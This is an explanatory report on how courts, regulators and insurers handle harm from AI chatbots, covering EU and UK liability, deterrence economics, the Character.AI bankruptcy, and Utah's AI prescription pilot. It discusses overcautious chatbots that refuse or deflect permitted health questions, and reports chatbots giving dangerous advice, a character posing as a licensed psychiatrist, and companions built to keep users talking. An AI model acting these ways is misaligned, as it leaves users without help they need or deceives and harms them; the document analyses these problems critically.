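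The directive applies only to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. GPT-4o was released before then, so it isn't covered, though a substantial update to an existing system can count as a new product. Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date. EU law generally doesn't let a person enforce a directive against a private company, so if France were late, the woman would have to rely mainly on older French rules.

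The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law still governs negligence claims against companies, including those for financial loss.

### Whose words are they?

German courts have begun to treat AI-generated text as the words of the company whose system produced it. In May 2026 a Munich court took this view in an order about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. A Hamburg court had taken a similar view in September 2025, when it ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false statement about a campaign group.

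These orders matter because European law's liability shield, which is similar to Section 230, does not cover a company's own words. But the person suing still needs a legal claim, and a false statement about an organisation fits existing German law more easily than a bad answer about a sedative.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has no statute specifically on harm from chatbots. The Online Safety Act requires services to deal with content that promotes suicide, but Peart and colleagues report that general-purpose assistants have so far fallen outside the Act's narrow definitions.

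In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on how English law deals with harm from AI. The statement is not binding, but judges may find it persuasive. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, it concludes that strict product liability is probably relevant only when AI is built into a physical product, such as a household appliance. A British user of ChatGPT would therefore normally have to prove carelessness, while a user in Ireland or France might not have to.

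The taskforce thinks courts should look for carelessness in how a company designed, tested and released a chatbot, and pay less attention to the answer itself. An American jury might apply a similar standard in Bowen Wan's case by considering what a reasonable AI developer would have done. The taskforce also suggests that someone who merely passes on AI-generated information, with no knowledge or belief about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. OpenAI might rely on that, although it also built the system.

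For advice, the most promising route is negligent misstatement, a claim that someone gave careless information to a person who relied on it. Jasper Wong, writing in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, thinks chatbot providers probably owe such a duty, though no British court has decided the point. He applies six questions that the UK Supreme Court set out in 2021:

1. Does the law compensate this kind of harm?
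2. Which risks did the defendant have a duty to guard against?
3. Was the defendant careless?
4. Did the carelessness cause the loss?
5. Is the loss closely enough connected to those risks?
6. Is the loss too remote, or did something else cause it?

Wong expects the second question to be the hardest, and a case from the same year shows why it matters. A doctor wrongly led a woman to believe she did not carry the gene for haemophilia, and she later had a son with both haemophilia and autism. The doctor had to pay the costs of the haemophilia but not the autism, because the woman had consulted her only about haemophilia.

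The answer would depend heavily on how the company describes its chatbot. Wong suggests that a company selling an "intelligent assistant" may have to provide service similar to a human secretary's. That standard would do little to help the woman taking alprazolam, since people don't expect a secretary to know how to stop a sedative. She would have a stronger argument that a company whose chatbot gives detailed medical answers has taken on more than its advertising suggests. Wong thinks a court would consider everything relevant that the chatbot and the company told her, and that a general disclaimer would not eliminate the duty. In Britain, a business also can't use its terms to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

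The nearest precedent is a Canadian case about Air Canada's chatbot, which wrongly told a grieving customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt received about 650 Canadian dollars. Wong doubts that an individual misled by ChatGPT would find it worthwhile to sue OpenAI.

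## Does the threat of damages make AI companies more careful?

The 650 Canadian dollars awarded to Jake Moffatt gave Air Canada little reason to improve its chatbot, but a much larger award might have. When the expectation of a sanction makes a person or company more careful, lawyers call it deterrence. A careless doctor can lose money, patients and a licence, while an AI company mainly stands to lose money. Whether lawsuits can substitute for professional sanctions therefore depends largely on how well damages deter carelessness.

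### When a safeguard pays for itself

In standard economic theory, a company adds a safeguard if doing so costs less than the damages it expects to avoid. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand defined negligence in much the same way, as skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it guarded against multiplied by the probability of that harm.

Suppose a safeguard costs $4 million a year and prevents one death a year, valued at $10 million. Adding it would benefit society by $6 million a year. If the company had to pay $10 million for every such death, it would also gain $6 million, so it would have a financial reason to add the safeguard without being ordered to. But many families never sue, and some of those who do will lose. If only one such death in five leads to payment, the safeguard saves the company an average of $2 million a year, which is less than it costs, so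 a company that cared only about profit would not add it.

| Share of deaths that lead to payment | Company's expected saving | Is the $4 million safeguard worth it to the company? | Award per paid death that would equal the full harm | Punitive part, as a multiple of compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 million | Yes | $10 million | 0 |
| 50% | $5 million | Yes | $20 million | 1 |
| 20% | $2 million | No | $50 million | 4 |
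| 5% | $0.5 million | No | $200 million | 19 |

The company also pays legal fees and loses customers through bad publicity. If these added $12 million to the cost of each paid claim, the safeguard would save $4.4 million a year even at one paid claim in five, and would be worth adding.

Punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation to punish the defendant, could correct the shortfall. If the one family in five that wins received $50 million, the company would again pay an average of $10 million per death. The general rule is to set total damages at the harm divided by the share of cases that lead to payment.

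American courts can apply this rule only to a limited extent. In 2003 the US Supreme Court wrote that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and that when the compensation is already substantial, an equal amount may be the limit. In 2007 it ruled that jurors may not punish a company for harming people outside the case. A lawyer therefore can't ask a jury to multiply an award by five because four other families never sued, although that is the economic reason for multiplying it. In the example, punitive damages equal to the compensation would bring the total award to $20 million and the expected saving to $4 million, which only just covers the cost of the safeguard.

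California also requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and someone senior at the company must have committed or approved it. The Raines' allegation that OpenAI deliberately removed a safeguard would matter a great deal under this standard.

### Lawsuits compared with regulation

A government could instead require the safeguard and check that the company has it. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

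An AI company knows far more about its chatbot than a regulator does. OpenAI has the chat logs and can try out a safeguard on thousands of conversations. If a regulator wrote a detailed rule about questions on sedatives, the model might change before the rule took effect. This favours liability, under which the company chooses the safeguard and a court judges the choice afterwards. However, fear of lawsuits can discourage a company from looking for problems. If an internal test finds dangerous answers and the company is slow to fix them, the test becomes evidence for punitive damages. A regulator could make such tests compulsory.

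Google could pay almost any award, but a start-up with $3 million in assets can't lose more than $3 million. It would have no financial reason to buy the $4 million safeguard, even if every death led to a successful claim. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

Most bad advice is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. The parents of a teenager who died have good reason to search his phone, and a lawyer may take their case for a share of the award. But the woman who stopped taking alprazolam may never connect her seizure with the chatbot. Even if she does, she may struggle to find a lawyer. Suppose her broken shoulder and lost wages are worth $80,000. A lawyer working for a third of that would earn about $27,000, and expert witnesses could easily cost more. A company could make this mistake many times without paying anyone.

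Lawsuits cost nothing until someone is hurt, while a government has to pay inspectors every year. But lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. In a 2006 study of 1,452 malpractice claims, David Studdert and colleagues found that administration, including lawyers, experts and courts, cost 54 cents for every dollar that patients received. A small number of companies run the most popular chatbots, so inspecting them would probably take fewer staff than inspecting the restaurants of one large city.

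There is a case for holding chatbot companies liable for harmful advice because they know more than regulators about the risks, but there is also a case for regulation because a company that causes harm may never be sued. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concludes that using both is generally better than relying on either alone. A regulator can't tailor a rule to every company, so it can set a minimum that suits most of them, and the threat of damages gives the more dangerous companies a reason to take more care than the minimum requires.

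### What malpractice suits have done for doctors

The Harvard Medical Practice Study reviewed about 30,000 records of patients in New York hospitals in 1984 and matched them with malpractice claims. Eight of the 280 patients injured by negligent care filed a claim, or about 1.5 per cent when weighted to represent the whole state. Most of the matched claims involved care that the reviewers did not consider negligent.

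If deaths linked to chatbots led to payment that rarely, the safeguard in the example would save the company only about $150,000 a year. The comparison is a little unfair, because many of the New York injuries were minor and families are more likely to sue over a death.

Deterrence is also weaker if careful doctors have to pay as often as careless ones. A follow-up of the New York claims found that the severity of a patient's disability predicted payment but negligence did not, though it covered only 46 closed claims. But in Studdert and colleagues' much larger study, patients received payment in 73 per cent of the claims where an error had caused an injury and in 28 per cent of those without an error.

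In 2020 Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of whether care is better where doctors face a greater risk of liability. Outside obstetrics, 15 of 20 studies of patient deaths found no link and five found limited evidence of one. In obstetrics, nine studies found no link and seven found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found a link.

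One of the reviewers, Michael Frakes, had earlier studied American military hospitals with Jonathan Gruber. Active-duty soldiers could not sue over careless treatment there, but their families could, and everyone could sue a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber also used the closure of some base hospitals, which moved patients to civilian ones for reasons unrelated to their health. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on inpatient care by 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. On this evidence, the threat of a lawsuit mainly led to extra tests and treatment that did little good.

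By contrast, Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found in 2022 that hospital safety gradually worsened after states capped malpractice damages, even for kinds of error that rarely lead to lawsuits. They compared five states that capped damages for pain and other non-financial losses between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not. To measure safety, they counted preventable events, such as an instrument left inside a patient or an infection from a catheter.

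These findings conflict partly because the studies measure different things. Most hospital deaths reflect how ill the patient was, so better care may barely change the death rate. A count of instruments left inside patients is more sensitive to the quality of care, but it depends on how hospitals record them. Zabinski and Black also found that the effect built up over several years, which a shorter study could miss. But their result rests on only five states, and other things may have changed there at the same time.

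The studies also compare different levels of threat. A cap on damages reduces some payments but leaves doctors liable. Immunity removes the threat completely, but a military doctor who treats both soldiers and their families may not change habits between patients. The families' claims also pose little financial threat to the doctor, because the federal government pays them.

Civilian doctors also have insurance, and their premiums usually depend more on specialty and location than on their record. This is a reason to expect damages to influence a large AI company more than they influence a doctor, if the company pays much of the cost itself. A company can also calculate the value of a safeguard in advance and install it for every user, while a doctor has to avoid mistakes in each decision. But many injured users will never sue, just as most of the injured New York patients didn't.

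Lawsuits can also help a profession learn. In the 1980s American anaesthetists, who were paying very high premiums, began to collect insurers' files on closed claims. In 1989 reviewers of more than 1,000 of these claims judged that better monitoring could have prevented nearly a third of the injuries. Anaesthesia became much safer in this period, although much of the improvement came from new equipment and professional standards. AI companies could learn from each other's cases in the same way, but confidential settlements make this difficult.

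There is even less evidence that licensing boards deter carelessness. The campaign group Public Citizen found in 2011 that state boards had taken no action against 55 per cent of the 10,672 doctors whom hospitals had disciplined by restricting or removing their right to practise there. A 2017 study found that the rate of board discipline varied fourfold between states, probably more because of differences between the boards than between the doctors. Neither study measured whether fear of the board made other doctors more careful. Boards can stop dangerous doctors from practising, but they do so less often than patients might assume.

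### Character.AI runs out of money

Damages deter a company only if it expects to be able to pay them. Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, three years after investors valued it at $1 billion. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026).

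The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.ai's bankruptcy. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that legal costs contributed but the business was unsustainable even without them. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to the chief executive's court declaration, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. A company in that position has little financial reason to fear a large judgment, because its owners may lose everything anyway.

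In December Smirks and Pangs, a company backed by an investment fund, won the auction for the Character.ai app with a bid of just over $32 million. Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a licence to some of Character.ai's technology, along with some other assets, for $20 million. A court hearing on both sales is scheduled for 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expects them to close around the end of the month, according to its statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

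The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash. The company had more than $50 million in debt when it filed, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. If its losses continued at the August rate, they would add more than $20 million by the end of December.

Injured families would be paid only after lenders with security over the company's assets, then the costs of the bankruptcy and some unpaid wages and taxes. They would share the rest with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. In an invented example, if $15 million were left and the company owed this group $60 million, each creditor would receive 25 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $10 million judgment would get $2.5 million. Liability insurance could add to this if the company had a policy that covered the claim. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the early court filings about how the company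 would treat the lawsuits.

The buyer will probably not have to pay for earlier harm. The company proposes to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). The new owner would be responsible for what the chatbots do after the sale. Some older claims might survive. In 2016 a federal appeals court let drivers sue the new General Motors over faulty ignition switches, because the old company had known of the fault and had not properly notified them before its bankruptcy sale. A Character.AI user who connects an injury with the app only later might make a similar argument.

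Much of a technology company's value is in its staff, whom creditors can't sell. Lang (2026), in *Disney Budgets $180M For Staff From Bankrupt Character.AI*, reports that Disney is recruiting most of Character.AI's staff. 杨 (2026), citing Bloomberg in *Character.AI绝大部分员工有望被迪士尼雇佣，前三年总计可获 1.8 亿美元薪酬*, reports that the $180 million covers three years' pay for more than 60 people, with another $30 million for those who stay. This is pay for future work, so Disney isn't taking it from the families, but it has set aside about ten times as much for staff as it is paying for the licence and other assets.

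### Who else can pay?

The freeze on lawsuits normally protects only the bankrupt company, so families can still pursue other defendants. Google matters most because it can easily pay. In August 2024, two months before Megan Garcia sued, Google made a $2.7 billion deal for Character.AI's technology and founders, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). The families' lawyers argue that the founders developed the underlying technology at Google and left after it refused to release their chatbot. In testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a Texas mother who is suing over harm to her autistic son accuses Google of knowingly helping to develop Character.AI.

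In May 2025, Judge Conway refused to release Google and the founders from Garcia's case (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). She accepted that Google might be liable for supplying a component of the product and for knowingly assisting the company. Google later joined the settlement, so no court decided whether it was responsible. If Google had won an early dismissal, families suing now might have only a bankrupt company to pursue.

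Investors are harder to hold liable, because a shareholder can normally lose only the money already invested unless a court finds that the owners misused the company as a front for themselves. The Raines name ten unidentified investors as defendants, but the family would probably have to show that those investors took part in harmful decisions. Most of Google's payment in 2024 reportedly went to buy out Character.AI's shareholders, including the founders. Creditors can sometimes recover such payments if a court finds that the payments left the company unable to pay its debts. Founders who expect to sell their shares within three years have less reason to worry about a lawsuit that may take five years to reach judgment.

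Insurance could compensate families who sue a small company, but insurers are wary of AI. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley also asked regulators for permission to exclude various AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions. Insurance also weakens deterrence, as it does for doctors, unless insurers charge careless companies more. To do that, insurers would need better evidence of which safeguards prevent harm.

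Open-weight models pose the greatest difficulty. Anyone can download, change and run one on their own computer. If an anonymous hobbyist removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, a user who comes to harm may have nobody worth suing. The original developer can argue that someone else made the dangerous change. If the developer is abroad, an American family might win a judgment and still struggle to collect it. The EU's revised product liability directive doesn't apply to free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the hobbyist would probably escape liability there too.

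### What changed after the lawsuits

Both of the most frequently sued companies have added safeguards, but lawsuits were only one of several pressures on them.

| Date | Pressure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Company announces safety measures, including a crisis-line pop-up |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | More restricted model for users under 18 |
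| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI announces parental controls and special handling of crisis conversations a week later |
| September 2025 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) questions seven companies; Senate hearing; three more suits against Character.AI | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| October 2025 | California passes its companion chatbot law; senators propose banning companion chatbots for minors | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for minors |

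GZERO Media's *Is AI responsible for a teen's suicide* points out that search engines and social media had offered crisis-line pop-ups for years. The feature was cheap and familiar, so the company might have added it much earlier if it had expected to pay damages for leaving it out.

The ban on open-ended chat went much further. From 25 November 2025, users under 18 could still make videos and stories with characters but could no longer hold ordinary conversations with them. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company attributed the decision at least partly to questions from regulators, though it was unlikely to credit the lawsuits while it was defending them. The announcement came a day after the senators introduced their bill and a year after Garcia sued, which suggests that the prospect of a legal ban influenced at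 least the timing. The company could also afford the ban, since only about one in ten of the platform's American accounts belongs to a minor.

OpenAI acted faster, announcing parental controls that let a parent link an account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off its memory and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. The company also began sending some sensitive conversations to slower models that it said followed safety guidelines more reliably. OpenAI said this work was under way before the announcement. No court had ruled by then, so a company that feared only damages could have waited. But the Raines' story had been front-page news for a week, and parents were deciding whether to let their children keep using ChatGPT.

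Meta wasn't a defendant in these chatbot suits, but it also announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, after Reuters had published internal Meta guidelines that allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Publicity and pressure from regulators can therefore produce similar changes without a suit against the company. But much of that publicity comes from lawsuits. Parents who had sued testified at the Senate hearing, and reporters learned what the chatbots had written from the families' complaints, so the lawsuits deserve some credit for the changes that followed, as do regulators.

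Lawsuits seem to have changed less for adults. The families' lawyer, Meetali Jain, told Nolan that the ban didn't alter the features that make users dependent. In 2026, Character.AI announced further measures, including better help for users who mention suicide and closer monitoring of conversations (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). Yet that year a Pennsylvania investigator found Emilie, the character that claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, even though Garcia had complained in 2024 about characters posing as therapists. Nobody has published evidence that any of these changes reduced deaths.

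The law of evidence also affects how quickly companies improve a product after an accident. Federal courts don't let plaintiffs use a later improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective, because companies might otherwise delay repairs to avoid creating evidence against themselves. California has a similar rule for negligence, but its supreme court decided in 1974 that the rule doesn't cover strict product liability. The families in the ChatGPT cases could therefore try to use the parental controls as evidence that a safer design was possible. OpenAI added the controls anyway, which suggests that it was more worried about leaving ChatGPT unchanged than about giving the families that evidence.

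### When caution harms users

The threat of damages can also make a company too cautious, because damages reflect the harm a chatbot causes but not the harm it prevents. A user who gets a dangerous answer may sue, but if the chatbot refuses a question and the user comes to harm without an answer, the company will almost certainly not have to pay. It normally has no duty to rescue a stranger.

Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot how to stop taking a sedative (all figures here are invented). It tells most of them to reduce the dose slowly with a doctor's help, which prevents 20 seizures among people who would otherwise have stopped overnight. It gives a few of them a bad answer, which causes five seizures. If the company earns a cent per question, it makes $1,000, while a single successful claim might cost it $80,000. Refusing all these questions is cheaper for the company, even though 15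 more people would have a seizure.

A referral can have the same effect as a refusal. "Please speak to your doctor" is good advice for someone who has one, but some people ask chatbots about their health because they can't afford a doctor. A crisis line may help a suicidal user, but a chatbot that gives the number and drops the subject whenever users mention feeling hopeless may teach them to stop mentioning it. The extra care in the military hospital study may have been wasteful, but those patients at least received treatment.

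In October 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, that this had made it less useful to many people without such problems, and that the company would relax the restrictions for most users. Adults had also complained that OpenAI was moving their conversations to a more cautious model without asking. Such complaints are weak evidence of serious harm, but they show that customers press companies to be less cautious, against the pressure from plaintiffs. Annoyed customers can cancel a subscription, but people in crisis may have no other source of help.

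Taking a chatbot away from someone who depends on it can also cause harm. When Character.AI announced its ban for minors, Jain welcomed it but warned about the psychological effect of cutting off young users suddenly. Knox and colleagues list vulnerability to being discontinued among the potentially harmful traits of AI companions, though they also describe possible benefits, such as better emotional well-being. A lawsuit that forces a company to close could end millions of these relationships in a day. Garcia's allegations are a strong reason to keep a 14-year-old out of a sexual conversation with a chatbot, but less of a reason to take a companion away from a lonely adult.

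If a chatbot refuses to answer the woman taking alprazolam and she turns to an altered open-weight model, she will be more likely to get a dangerous answer and less likely to recover damages if it harms her.

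## What could replace the sanctions that professionals face?

Damages can make a company pay for harm, but they don't ensure that a chatbot is tested before people use it or withdrawn if it is dangerous. Several proposals would add such controls. Most borrow methods that governments already use for doctors, medicines or cars, and Utah has begun to try one of them.

### Licensing the system

A regulator could license chatbots, much as doctors are licensed. It would test a system before the system advised anyone, as examinations test doctors, and decide which tasks it may perform. If the system proved dangerous, the regulator would suspend its licence, as a medical board can suspend a doctor's.

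In January 2026 Utah launched a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic performs a single task, renewing prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other drugs. The system then approves a renewal or refers her to a doctor. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits the system to 192 drugs and excludes controlled substances, so it could not renew a prescription for alprazolam. The agreement also bars the system from changing anyone's treatment.

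Supervision relaxes in stages. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy, and from then on only a monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent. The state can end the arrangement at any time.

Doctronic has no licence. The state has promised not to enforce its licensing rules against this use of the system as long as the company keeps to the agreement. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, outlines something closer to a licence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medicines and medical devices, would evaluate the system's training. The state would then monitor a "digital residency" and keep the power to act later.

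According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases in the pilot's first five months, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two supported 97 per cent of the recommended renewals. In about two of every 100 requests, then, the system recommended a renewal that neither doctor supported. In the final stage, most such renewals would reach a pharmacy before any doctor saw them.

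The system referred the other 28 per cent of cases to a doctor, and the doctors thought nearly a third of those referrals were overcautious. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more. The state welcomed the caution and wrote that "we aren't rushing" to reduce it, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a small sample that Doctronic's own doctors reviewed, and they measure agreement with doctors, not patients' health. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found potential weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

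The medical board learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend it immediately, arguing that without a clinical judgement at each renewal, patients can stay on outdated treatment for years. Officials refused the next day, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that doctors were still checking every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. A full licensing scheme would have to settle who decides on suspension. The AI office is required to encourage experiments as well as supervise them, and most of the board's members belong to professions that could lose work to AI.

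In October, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually run without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026). One of them, an app from Nolla Health, issues first prescriptions for acne creams. The company worked with the medical board before its launch, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

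The main objection to licensing is that it covers too little. Utah's agreement doesn't apply to ChatGPT or even to Doctronic's own free health chatbot, which had handled more than 14 million chats by the time the company applied. A state could require a licence for any chatbot that gives personal medical advice, but that would be a much broader version of Illinois's ban on AI therapy. It would raise greater free speech problems and do more harm to people without a doctor.

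### Suspending a model with millions of users

Passing an examination is weaker evidence of competence for a chatbot than for a doctor. Language models have passed medical licensing examinations since 2023, yet people in the Oxford study often made poor choices with a chatbot's help. A useful examination would include conversations with ordinary people who leave out symptoms.

The test would also have to be very long. If a system answers 1,000 test questions without a dangerous mistake, its true rate of dangerous mistakes could still plausibly be as high as about 3 in 1,000. More than 230 million people reportedly ask ChatGPT for medical advice each week. If each asked only one question, an error rate of 3 in 1,000 would mean about 690,000 dangerous answers a week. A perfect score on a million questions would lower that upper limit to about 690 a week.

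When a board suspends a doctor, his patients can usually see someone else, but suspending ChatGPT would cut off hundreds of millions of people at once, some of whom have no doctor. A regulator would hesitate to do that, and the company would know it. Still, Italy came close in March 2023, when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks while the company improved its privacy notices and began asking users to confirm their age.

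A partial suspension would do less damage than a full one. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, but Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. In Utah, one drug has come off Doctronic's list while the pilot has continued. A regulator could similarly order a company to stop its chatbot from giving tapering schedules for sedatives, but let it keep explaining the risks.

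Frequent updates are a harder problem, because the model that passed the examination may not be the one in use next month. A full examination for every version would delay safety fixes. The regulator could instead run a fixed set of tests before each release and save the full examination for major changes. Licensing the company for a particular use would make sense, because if the licence belonged to one version of the model, the company could retire a suspended version and release a nearly identical one. Users may also resist a change of model. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but after complaints it restored the older model for paying users within days.

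### Approval as a medical device

The FDA reviews some medical software before it goes on sale and can force unsafe products off the market. Software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The intended use depends largely on how the company describes the product, which gives OpenAI a reason to keep saying that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. The FDA has so far declined to regulate consumer health chatbots.

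The FDA has also signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own laws but not federal ones. Utah's pilots may therefore depend on the FDA's decision not to intervene, which a new administration could reverse.

The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would allow an AI system to prescribe drugs if the state had authorised it to do so and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill doesn't address who would pay for a wrong prescription, and it is not known to have become law.

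In 2022 Congress addressed part of the problem of updates by letting a company submit a plan for future changes along with its device. Changes within an approved plan need no new application. This approach suits a system like Nolla's, which can only choose from a list of approved treatments, better than it suits a chatbot that can discuss anything.

However, FDA approval can prevent patients from suing. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled against a man injured when a balloon catheter burst in his artery, holding that federal law bars most state-law claims over the design of a device that has passed the FDA's most demanding review. Most devices go through a quicker process that doesn't have this effect. If Congress brought chatbots under the FDA, it would need to preserve injured users' claims explicitly. Otherwise, the woman taking alprazolam could be unable to sue, even if regulation made the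 chatbot safer.

### A person who signs off

Some proposals would make a licensed professional responsible for a chatbot's advice, so that someone has to explain it and could lose a licence over it. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged Utah's medical board to push for physician oversight of the Doctronic pilot.

Oversight by doctors is useful only if they have time to read the answers. Reviewing one answer a week for each of ChatGPT's 230 million weekly health users, at one minute per answer, would take about 96,000 doctors working full time. A scheme with fewer doctors would have them sign for thousands of answers they had barely read.

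The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they hardly control. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators criticised the driver, who had been looking at her phone, but also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

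In its agreement, Utah has promised not to discipline a clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient. This is fair to the clinician, who made no decision, but patients may assume that the prescriber named on a prescription could lose their licence over it.

Naming an executive who can delay a release would be more useful. Britain introduced a similar rule for banks in 2016. Senior managers there have defined responsibilities, and regulators can fine or ban a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. Regulators have punished few managers so far. An AI company's head of safety could be responsible for testing in the same way, but it would be unfair to punish her for a launch she opposed and could not stop.

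### A duty of loyalty

A doctor must advise in the patient's interest, and the law professor Jack Balkin wants to extend this duty to technology companies. In 2016 he argued that companies such as Google and Facebook should be "information fiduciaries" that owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, because they know a great deal about their users, who can't easily check what the companies do with that knowledge. A duty of loyalty would bar a chatbot company from training its model to keep a lonely user talking against his own interests, or to recommend a sleep remedy because the manufacturer had paid. That duty alone would not help the woman taking alprazolam if the bad answer was an unintentional error.

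Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and the law professor David Pozen objected in 2019 to treating companies as fiduciaries for their users. They argued that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, and can't also be loyal to users if the company's profits depend on holding users' attention. They also feared that the title of fiduciary would make these companies look trustworthy and distract from stronger reforms, such as breaking them up.

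Balkin replied that directors must obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable, so a legal duty to users would limit what they may do for shareholders. This answers the legal conflict well, but the commercial pressure would remain. A user would have to prove that a company made its model agreeable to increase use rather than because people prefer a friendly chatbot.

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. This makes the conflict less stark, but only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. Bills to create a duty of loyalty to users have not passed, including the Data Care Act, which Senator Brian Schatz first introduced in 2018.

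### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance would help people injured by a company that later files for bankruptcy, as Character Technologies did in October 2026. Some states require doctors to carry malpractice insurance, and California requires companies that test self-driving cars to show they could pay $5 million in damages. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for robots and a fund to cover harm caused by uninsured robots, but the EU has adopted neither.

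Doctronic's malpractice policy explicitly covers its AI, company officials told Medical Economics (2026). An insurer can estimate the risk of an AI renewing prescriptions for 192 familiar drugs. ChatGPT's risk would be much harder to estimate, and several insurers want to exclude generative AI from coverage altogether. States require car insurers to divide up the dangerous drivers they would otherwise refuse, and they could make insurers do the same with AI companies.

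An insurance policy also pays only what the company legally owes. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system (Mello, 2026, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*). If a court enforced that disclaimer, the insurer might have little to pay. The agreement with the state preserves injured patients' existing legal remedies, and Utah's slides record a later change to the terms "to clarify liability". Utah could go further, since its law allows such agreements to include restitution to users (JD Supra, *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance*).

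### A no-fault fund

A compensation fund would pay injured users without requiring proof that a company was careless. The best-known American model is the vaccine injury programme, which Congress created in 1986 after lawsuits had driven manufacturers out of the market. It is funded by a tax on each vaccine dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. Court officials called special masters decide claims without a jury. If the injury appears on an official table and began within the listed time, they presume that the vaccine caused it. The programme usually pays the claimant's lawyer even if the claim fails. It limits payments for pain and for death to $250,000 each, and has paid more than $5 billion.

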